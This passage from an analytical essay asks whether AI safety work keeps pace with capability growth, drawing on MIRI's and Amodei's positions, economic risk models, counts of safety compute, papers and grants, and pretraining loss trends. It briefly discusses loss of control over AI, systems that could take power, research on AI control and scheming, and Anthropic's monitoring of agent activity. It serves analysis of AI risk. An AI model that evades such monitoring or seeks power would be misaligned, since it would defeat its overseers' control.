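The point about testing looks like the strongest part of the argument. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because developers can examine a system and retrain it, and MIRI grants that training is much less random than natural selection. Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't quite make superintelligence absolutely excessive, because MIRI expects that safe designs exist in principle and wants a halt until superintelligence can be made safe. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said that none of the difficulties he listed would be impossible for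 human science with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The book's online companion, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, says that the authors don't want a proof or zero risk and that they approve of society taking justified risks. In the terms used above, required safety work on this view is finite but enormous, and actual safety work grows slowly whatever anyone spends on it. The overproduction is therefore relative, but so large that a halt is the only practical remedy for a long time.

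The public campaigns are ambiguous in the same way. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The safety condition is relative in George's sense, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell read it that way when he signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry signed for an absolute reason, that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, the safety condition can never be met. The demand for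 public support is separate from safety, because it would rule out even a perfectly safe superintelligence that most people didn't want.

In the United States, the proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar, 2026) addresses both kinds of excess. It would pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules for developing it safely, and would ban superintelligence with no such condition. The bill's summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do, which includes matching human performance across a broad range of tasks as well as being able to overthrow the government, so evidence that a particular system was safe would make no difference. The stated reason for the ban is more conditional than the ban itself. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) refers to "machines humans cannot control",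 which leaves open what should happen if people learned to control them. Some of the bill's supporters in the industry also sound less absolute than the ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path, and who calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

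Amodei takes the opposing view that the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He thinks it is a mistake to picture AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Safeguards and testing affect whether someone can use a system to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. Careful training, tools for looking inside a model, and a willingness to hold it back affect whether people lose control of it. He writes that the risk can never be exactly zero, but the right choices can make it very small. He believes safe AI is possible and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in this being true, though he also argues that the whole industry should slow down.

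Amodei's reply works against anyone who thinks the risk is fixed. It works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares, who also think the risk depends on how people build AI, but say no one yet knows an adequate way to build it. They disagree with Amodei mostly about whether developers can learn what they need from systems weak enough that mistakes are survivable. If those lessons carry over to stronger systems, safety work done along the way can meet the requirement. But if the lessons stop applying once a system could take power, developers might see no shortfall on any of their measures for years, then find out at the next step that it was enormous.

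## What economic models say about the right proportion

Nobody has measured how much safety work AI requires, but a few economists have derived a similar quantity from assumptions about how risk changes as an economy grows. Most of their models cover technology in general, with AI as one danger among several, and measure progress by consumption rather than by what machines can do. They are still useful here because they provide a basis for the exponent $a$, which the earlier examples assumed.

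### Where the exponent comes from

The main model comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. It has two industries. One makes consumer goods, and the other makes "safety goods", a category broad enough to cover pollution control, nuclear treaties and laboratory precautions. Each employs workers, who produce the goods, and scientists, who find better ways to produce them. Let $C$ now stand for total consumption instead of AI capability, and $H$ for the total output of safety goods. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) is

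$$d = d_0\,C^{e}H^{-b},$$

where $e$ says how strongly consumption raises the risk and $b$ how strongly safety lowers it. The formula uses totals, not amounts per person, because what matters is how much dangerous biotechnology or how many warheads exist, however many people share the planet with them.

Suppose society wants to keep $d$ below some limit $L$. Rearranging the formula gives

$$H \ge \left(\frac{d_0}{L}\right)^{1/b} C^{e/b}.$$

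This is the earlier formula $R = kC^a$ with $a = e/b$, though Aschenbrenner does not write it this way. The exponent is therefore how strongly progress creates danger divided by how strongly safety work removes it. With his illustrative values, $e = 0.4$ and $b = 0.3$, the exponent is about 1.33, and doubling consumption requires about 2.5 times as much safety. If the two values were swapped, the exponent would be 0.75 and doubling consumption would require only 1.7 times as much. The limit on risk matters even more than the exponent. With $b = 0.3$, halving the risk a society tolerates requires ten times as much safety at the same level of consumption.

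Aschenbrenner also considers a society that always assigns the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety. Both industries then grow at the same rate. The yearly risk falls towards zero if $e$ is smaller than $b$, settles at a constant if they are equal, and grows without limit if $e$ is larger. With his illustrative values, the risk rises by about 7% each time both industries double. Even a constant risk is eventually fatal, since at 0.1% a year humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Long-term survival therefore depends on safety growing faster than the inequality above requires.

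Aschenbrenner thinks $e$ is probably larger than $b$. The world economy has grown many times over in the past century. The danger of self-destruction seems to have grown with it, even though people spent almost nothing on preventing such catastrophes a century or two ago and spend something now. If the share going to safety has not fallen while the risk has risen, the formula implies that $e$ exceeds $b$. The inference is reasonable, but he found no good data on safety spending and calls his evidence on the parameters sparse. The inference also groups all technologies together. Nuclear weapons account for much of the past rise in risk, and that history may not help much in estimating the exponent for AI.

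If the exponent is above a certain threshold, the danger grows faster than safety research can reduce it, even when nearly everyone works on safety. This is because growth in the model ultimately comes from a growing population, which adds to the danger as well as to the supply of ideas. Stopping growth doesn't prevent catastrophe either, because the risk stays fixed at a high level and catastrophe eventually happens. The threshold depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The estimates Aschenbrenner cites imply a threshold between 1.5 and 3, and he suspects the lower end is more realistic. The exponent he uses as an illustration, 1.33, is worryingly close to that lower end.

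### Why richer societies buy more safety

In the model, an impatient society that cares nothing for distant generations still moves people into safety work as it gets richer, because extra consumption loses value faster than extra life does. A second car adds less than the first, but a rich person has at least as much to lose by dying. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a year of life for an average American at about six times a year's consumption. Under one standard assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, someone twice as rich would value a year of life at thirteen times their doubled annual consumption.

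In Aschenbrenner's model, risk therefore rises and then falls. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists have proposed for pollution. At first people are poor enough to accept more danger in return for more goods. Later they shift workers, and then scientists, into safety, and the risk declines. In his simulation the yearly risk today is about 0.1%, around 95% of workers still make consumer goods, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is 19.3%. The process takes many centuries, so nobody can check it against data.

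The philosopher David Thorstad objected, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, that technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, not consumption. A later version of the model meets this objection. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), *Existential Risk and Growth*, the yearly risk is

$$d = d_0\,A^{p}x^{q},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, which sets how much society could consume, and $x$ is the fraction of that amount it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, by paying for precautions or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. This formula has no separate quantity of safety goods, so the exponent $e/b$ rests on the earlier version. But it still implies that the sacrifice must grow. In their simulation $p = 1$ and $q = 2$. To hold the risk constant from a starting point of no sacrifice, society would have to give up half its potential consumption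 once technology had improved fourfold, and three quarters once it had improved sixteenfold. People would still be consuming two and then four times as much as at the start. If $p$ were larger than $q$, even giving up every further gain would not stop the risk from rising.

With the new formula, the chance of long-term survival is about 65%, though the yearly risk today is still 0.1%. New assumptions about the future alone make a large difference, which is a good reason not to take either percentage as a forecast.

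### When faster growth lowers the total risk

These models are best known for the conclusion that faster growth can make humanity safer. If the yearly risk depends only on which technologies exist, and history passes through the same stages at any speed, then moving twice as fast through a dangerous stage halves the years people spend in it, and so halves the risk they run there. Faster growth also reduces the years of risk because, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts it, people sooner become rich enough "to pivot hard to safety". In Aschenbrenner's simulation, thirty years of faster population growth raise the chance of survival from 19.3% to 20.8%, even though an observer at the time would see only rising danger. A temporary boom that leaves the economy no larger in the long run lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points, because people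 run the extra risk without gaining lasting wealth.

The conclusion weakens if the danger comes from introducing new technologies and not from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also let the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress. If policy doesn't change, doubling the speed lowers the total risk when the yearly risk less than doubles, and raises it when the yearly risk more than doubles. AI's yearly risk may well more than double, because developers learn from one system how to make the next one safer, and more money can't speed up all of that learning. A good policy response makes the conditions for safe acceleration easier to meet, but doesn't guarantee that they will be met.

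For AI the more important condition is that everything has to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while the dangerous technology accelerates. Humanity may survive if the technology grows a little more slowly than in proportion to time, because the total risk is then finite, but catastrophe becomes certain if it grows a little faster than that. This is the same problem as in the watchmakers' example, with a far greater loss. The model therefore doesn't support speeding up AI capability alone while safety work stays at its present pace.

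Trammell and Aschenbrenner grant that slowing down can lower the total risk if policy fails badly enough for long enough. They also say that their argument does not count against regulating risky technology, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. The abstract of a newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), describes a "risk-minimizing technology growth rate", which is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, they say, faster growth involves no tradeoff between consumption and safety. This seems better than a general case for acceleration, because it allows that growth can be too fast.

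### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes AI's progress as given and asks only what share of national income people should spend on making it less dangerous. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then people can spend on reducing it, and each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. His baseline assumptions are deliberately cautious:

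- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- A sum equal to one year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, the sort of figure American regulators use, or about 180 years of average consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His answer changes a lot when he varies one assumption at a time.

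| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

The best share is highest when spending is moderately effective, because spending that hardly works has little point, and when spending works very well, a small amount buys most of the available safety. Jones also ran ten million simulations with random inputs, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mostly those where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

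The headline figure fails a simple check, however. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. The spending cuts the chance of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is worth $10 million. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model compares a life worth 180 years of consumption with one year of spending rather than ten. If we count all ten years, each share in the table applies to a risk about ten times as large. The best share is then roughly 8% of GDP for a 5% risk and 16% for a 10% risk. At the baseline risk of 1%, it is zero, and it stays zero until the risk is a little over 2%.

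This check applies to the March 2025 working paper. In the abstract of his 2025 book chapter of the same name, Jones still says that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers. He may well be right even if the arithmetic is off, because his 1% estimate of the risk was a low guess. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the researchers were not answering about the next ten years only. Those estimates, combined with his assumptions about what spending can achieve, would still justify spending several percent of GDP. Someone who puts the risk at 1% needs a different argument, such as concern for future generations.

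In his earlier paper, Jones asked how long society should run a dangerous AI that it cannot make safer. In his model, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a fixed yearly chance of ending the world. People should keep it running until a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. That threshold is 10 with a 1% risk and 5 with a 2% risk. Since a year of life is already worth about 6, people should switch off the AI with the 2% risk at once.

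How long they should run the safer one depends on how much they value extra consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as most economists believe, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. An AI that also cured diseases could justify much larger risks, because people would gain longer lives as well as more goods. Jones says he made up the two yearly risks.

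Neither paper derives a proportion between capability and safety. In the first, people choose how far to develop AI but cannot spend on safety, while in the second they choose how much to spend on safety but AI advances regardless. Aschenbrenner's model includes both choices, but it isn't specifically about AI.

### How far to trust them

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that how much AI risk is acceptable depends heavily on how averse to risk one is. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI brings disaster.) They imagine a benevolent planner who can choose 30% annual growth from advanced AI, at some risk that the AI kills everyone immediately. If each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. If the planner is moderately more averse to risk, well within the range that economists have estimated, the limit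 drops to about 0.3%. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety, which follows if one accepts the more cautious planner's preferences and thinks the real risk is above a fraction of a percent.

No such planner exists. Aschenbrenner concedes that real societies are unlikely to spend the right amount on safety, since everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Growiec and Prettner add that a handful of political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision about advanced AI, and that their careers suggest an unusual appetite for risk. The later, falling part of the Kuznets curve therefore describes what a sensible society would do, and is only weak evidence that companies competing to release AI systems will do the same.

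The models also treat safety as a single good that people can always buy more of. In Aschenbrenner's formula, enough $H$ can make the risk as low as anyone likes. In Jones's formula, with his baseline numbers, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk to 0.75%, a second year's to about 0.63%, and a third year's to about 0.56%, but no amount lowers it below 0.5%. If a society insisted on 0.4%, no amount of safety work would be enough, and the excess of capability would be absolute. Economics can't determine which formula is closer to the truth for AI, because that is a question about safety research.

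The constant exponent is itself an assumption. Growiec and Prettner try a formula in which the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds a fixed amount of risk instead of multiplying it. Suppose we keep Aschenbrenner's safety term and his $b = 0.3$, and consumption grows from a thousand times its starting level to a million times. To keep the risk constant, safety has to grow only tenfold under the logarithmic formula, but ten-thousandfold under Aschenbrenner's. The share of effort that should go to safety therefore shrinks under the logarithmic formula and rises under Aschenbrenner's, and we can't determine from existing data on AI which to expect.

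## How much effort goes into safety work

We can only estimate required safety work from models, but we can see evidence of the work people actually do in company experiments, published papers, and announced grants. These are inputs, so a count of them includes failed ideas that add nothing to $S$.

### Compute

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown. Safety research took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also reports that safety makes up about 12% of the research that AI systems carry out at Anthropic. This share may be higher because that figure leaves out the largest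 training runs.

Anthropic had a practical reason to count compute, which it considers "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An outsider can check how many chips a company runs more easily than what its engineers are thinking about.

The 6% probably understates safety's share of compute. According to IT之家, Anthropic left out any work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, models that screen conversations for misuse. Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute doesn't show the share of effort. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety, and each of the other 80 uses five times as much compute as a safety researcher. Safety then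 has 20% of the researchers but less than 5% of the compute.

The figure also covers only one week at one company, and a big training run that week would have lowered the share. Anthropic calls its measurements a prototype and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to check such figures. Other companies would have to use the same method before their figures could be compared with Anthropic's.

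The share also depends on what we divide by. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish breakdowns of their compute so that outsiders could verify a limit on capability research. Their example is an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capability research, 4% for other research, and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If the other research is all safety research, safety gets 4% of the company's total compute, or 6% of its research compute. If we also count the classifiers as safety research, the second figure becomes 11%.

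A share also hides the amount. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis that the research group Epoch AI published in November 2026, puts Anthropic's bill for computing at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. That is growth of about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The spending includes serving customers, so research compute may have grown faster or slower than this. If it grows fourfold a year from an index of 100, safety's compute could develop like this:

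| Year | All research compute | Safety at a constant 6% | Safety if its share halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 6 (6%) |
| 1 | 400 | 24 | 12 (3%) |
| 2 | 1,600 | 96 | 24 (1.5%) |
| 3 | 6,400 | 384 | 48 (0.75%) |

With a constant share, safety researchers have 64 times as much compute after three years. Even if their share falls to an eighth of its starting level, as in the last column, they have eight times as much, so it would be accurate to report either a collapse in safety's share or a boom in safety research. Whether the compute in either column is enough depends on the exponent $a$.

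### Papers

Papers provide a longer record than compute. The three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers from their titles and abstracts. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come. The percentages imply that papers on everything else rose from roughly 3,000 to roughly 11,000, so the conferences added about eight other papers for each additional safety paper. Safety research was catching up in relative terms, even though the gap in the number of papers grew.

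The classifier also sorted the safety papers by subject, and they are very unevenly spread. These are some of the categories:

| Subject | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause mistakes) | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
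| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Scheming and deception by models | 34 |
| Control (limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its developers) | 9 |

Conference papers are a poor measure of some kinds of safety work. Much of it appears in company reports, preprints and blog posts, and newer subjects seem especially likely to appear there. The count of nine papers on control in eight years is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and the table as a whole is better evidence of what academic reviewers see than of what safety researchers do.

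What counts as safety research is also debatable. The classifier put papers on truthfulness, reliability and explaining models' decisions in a separate class, and papers on fairness in another. A broader definition of safety would include many of these and give a higher share. Nobody scored the papers for their relevance to severe risks, so counting only work on catastrophes would give a lower share. The classifier also used only titles and abstracts, so some of the 25-fold increase in the share could come from researchers describing similar work as safety research now that the subject is fashionable, though that can hardly explain all of it.

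Most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available had one, though the search probably missed about a tenth of these links. Ordinary machine learning researchers have probably taken up the problem, which would be very good news, but the category has probably also filled up with papers only loosely related to it.

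*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) applies the same approach to the leading companies. It covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model classified each item as safety work or not by its title, and a fitted curve tracks the safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

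The last result surprised the author, who suggested that Anthropic's product teams had simply started to publish more. The count also missed a separate Anthropic website where the company posts much of its alignment research, which may also explain the result. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its frontier models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of its research.

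A deeper objection is that frontier companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Imagine a company that finishes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects in a year. It publishes 50% of the safety projects and 5% of the capability projects, or 50 safety papers and 45 capability papers. Safety appears to be 53% of its research when it is really 10%. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 2% of its capability projects, safety's apparent share rises to 74%, though its research is the same. We can't work out the true share from published work unless we know what fraction of each kind goes unpublished, and only the companies know that. Anthropic's compute figure is much better in this respect, since it includes research that the company will never publish.

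### People and money

Good counts of safety researchers are harder to find than counts of papers. Public staff figures for the leading companies generally cover all employees, including sales staff. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives the yearly growth in employees as 2.4-fold at Anthropic, twofold at OpenAI and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Job advertisements might eventually provide a better measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, and sorting them would show what share are for safety roles, though that would measure whom the companies want to hire rather than who currently works on safety.

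Safety's share of research compute can fall while the number of safety researchers grows, so a falling share would not by itself show that Anthropic was losing interest in safety. Suppose safety researchers remain a constant fraction of Anthropic's employees, so that their number grows 2.4-fold in a year, and each uses as much compute as before. If research compute grows fourfold, safety's share of it falls from 6% to 3.6%.

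Headcounts have the opposite weakness, because software now does some of the work. Each week, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work for closer examination and passes only about 50 of the most urgent to people. Counting the reviewers would miss nearly all of this effort, because the system is designed to let a few people supervise far more activity than they could read.

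Grant money is easier to trace. An inventory of individual grants for AI safety between 2005 and June 2026 adds up to about $764 million. Philanthropists provided nearly all the funding at first, but governments have become major funders. The British government's AI Security Institute accounts for about $159 million, and ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, for another $74 million. About $326 million of the total went to building up the field through institutions, fellowships and funds that make further grants, which means much of the money reached research only indirectly, if at all.

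The yearly rate rose only about 11%, from about $121 million in 2022 and 2023 ($242 million in total) to about $134 million in the two and a half years since the start of 2024 ($335 million in total). Even that may overstate the growth, because the inventory covers recent years more thoroughly. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $134 million on compute in about thirty hours.

That comparison isn't a ratio of safety to capability spending, because much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, and grants leave out what companies spend on their own safety research, which is probably an enormous amount. I assume that half of Anthropic's compute that quarter went to research and that safety received 6% of that half. I have no evidence for the one-half figure and chose it for convenience.

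At 6% of $5 billion, one company would have spent $300 million on compute for safety research in three months, nearly as much as all the grants in the inventory since the start of 2024. Interpretability is the largest subject among the conference papers but received only about $1 million of the inventory's grants, so companies and universities must have paid for most of it.

Investors have also put about $268 million into startups that sell safety products or do safety research. Including that money would raise the inventory's total by a third. Unlike grantmakers, investors expect a return, so their money tends to go to safety problems that customers will pay to solve.

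### Work that belongs on both sides

All these counts depend on someone deciding what is safety work. The hardest case to classify is learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and their colleagues developed the method in 2017 as safety research, to teach an AI system goals that nobody knew how to write down as a formula. Companies later adopted it as a standard part of building products.

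By a keyword count, preprints on learning from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. A similar count for interpretability rose from 69 to 657. If we treat both subjects as safety research and ignore any overlap, the total grew 26-fold in four years. If we leave out learning from human feedback because it is now ordinary product development, the growth is less than tenfold. The conference figures are less sensitive to how we classify the work. Moving all 457 papers on alignment training to the capability side lowers safety's overall share from 4.2% to 3.4%.

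Compute could be much more sensitive, because training on feedback is part of building a frontier model. Suppose 6 of every 100 units of research compute go to work that helps only safety, 14 (an invented figure) to work that helps both, and 80 to work that helps only capability.

| Where the shared work goes | Safety | Capability | Safety per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to capability | 6 | 94 | 0.06 |
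| Half to each | 13 | 87 | 0.15 |
| All to safety | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |

The ratio roughly quadruples between the first row and the last, even though the work being counted is the same. Anthropic used the rule in the first row, which is one reason its 6% is conservative. Dean and Larsen recommend the same rule, and count anything that makes AI more capable as capability research, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and there are many edge cases. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for work that greatly improves capability.

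That is sensible for enforcing a limit, since companies would otherwise have a strong reason to relabel their research. Dean and Larsen point out that this can happen without deliberate deception. But the rule is bad for measuring how much safety work people have done, because it does not count a method that made every chatbot less likely to help with a crime. A figure collected for one of these purposes can mislead when used for the other.

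To judge how a project affects the shortfall, it is probably best to count both its safety work and its effect on capability. A project narrows the shortfall if it adds more safety work than its effect on capability makes necessary. If $a = 1.5$, a project that makes systems 2% more capable raises required safety work by about 3%, so it has to contribute more than that to be worth doing on safety grounds. A developer might argue that a competitor would have made the same capability gain a month later, so the project is responsible only for the gain arriving a month earlier, and a smaller contribution to safety would justify it. This is sometimes right, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody is responsible for the total gain in capability.

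Sorting papers also gets harder as methods mature. If we stop counting work on a safety method once every company uses it, the field's greatest successes will look like a decline in safety research. But if we always count it, a paper on making a chatbot wittier will count as safety research because it uses human feedback. A count over several years should at least apply the same rule to every year, and preferably report the result under two rules.

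### Direction, neglect and sufficiency

Shares of inputs, used with care, are good at showing the direction of a trend. Safety's share of conference papers has risen so much that no reasonable change in the definition would reverse the trend. We can't judge a trend in compute yet, because the data cover only one week. If Anthropic repeated its measurement every few months with the same rules, changes in the share would probably be more informative than its level, since many of the biases would stay roughly constant.

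Shares can also reveal neglect, particularly when different inputs agree. A subject with few papers, few grants and little compute is probably neglected. When the inputs disagree, as with interpretability's many papers and tiny grants, the most likely explanation is that one of the counts covers the wrong sources.

These figures can't show whether safety work is sufficient. In that July week, Anthropic used 6 units of research compute for safety for every 94 it used for other purposes, a ratio of about 6.4%. Cotton-Barratt's safety tax covers all the work done so far, not one week's compute, but his examples show how widely the required ratio could vary. If the tax never rises above 0.1%, 6.4% is more than sixty times what is needed, but if it reaches a thousand times the spending on capability, 6.4% is less than one fifteen-thousandth of what is needed. Even a falling share could be good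 news, if researchers had just finished a large problem that only had to be solved once.

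## How fast capabilities advance

Judging whether there is enough safety work requires knowing how capable AI systems are, but capability has no natural unit. Developers and outside evaluators measure how well a model predicts text, how well it does on tests, and how much AI research it can take over. The choice of measure greatly affects the estimated rate of progress. By one measure, OpenAI's models improved about seven times faster in 2026 than before, and by another, Anthropic's improved roughly twice as fast as before.

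### Predicting text

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model works through an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each *token* (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. In later stages, above all *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Pretraining loss* measures only how well the model predicts text after the first stage. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". We do the same for every token in a text that the model hasn't seen, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

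$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0 would mean perfect prediction. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

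On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use this as a shared measure. He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He also published OpenAI's own measurements, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns are derived from them.

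| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The step from 40% to 47% looks small, given that it separates GPT-4 from a system that does original mathematics. Loss measures prediction precisely, but we can't infer from it which abilities will come with better prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. OpenAI's expectation about 0.68–0.70 is therefore an informed guess.

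OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Two straight lines fitted to the data meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

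The ratio is large partly because the first slope is shallow. As Mowshowitz points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, and most of the company's progress in between came from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous critic gw (2026) suggests that loss then fell faster because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. Assuming that the 0.76 model dates from the second half of 2026, loss has fallen by about 0.04 a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which is twice the early rate and far less than seven times. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, so the losses of the next few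 models should help to show whether this explanation is correct.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small.

### Why losses are hard to compare

Loss is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). One cuts the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. The first model scores 1,200/1,300, or 0.92, and the second scores 1,200/1,700, or 0.71. The difference comes entirely from how the text was cut, but on OpenAI's scale it is roughly the distance from GPT-4 to the range where the company expects transformative capabilities. A developer that had promised not to go below 0.80 could technically keep the promise by switching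 to longer tokens.

Dividing by the number of characters fixes this. If the passage has 4,000 characters, both models score 0.30 nats per character. It is unclear whether OpenAI made such a correction. Mowshowitz notes a concern about the switch from the token set of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o's, which is about twice as large. A larger set usually cuts text into fewer and longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look worse next to GPT-4 than they are, and the flat stretch before 2026 would hide some progress. That would exaggerate the acceleration, but it wouldn't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

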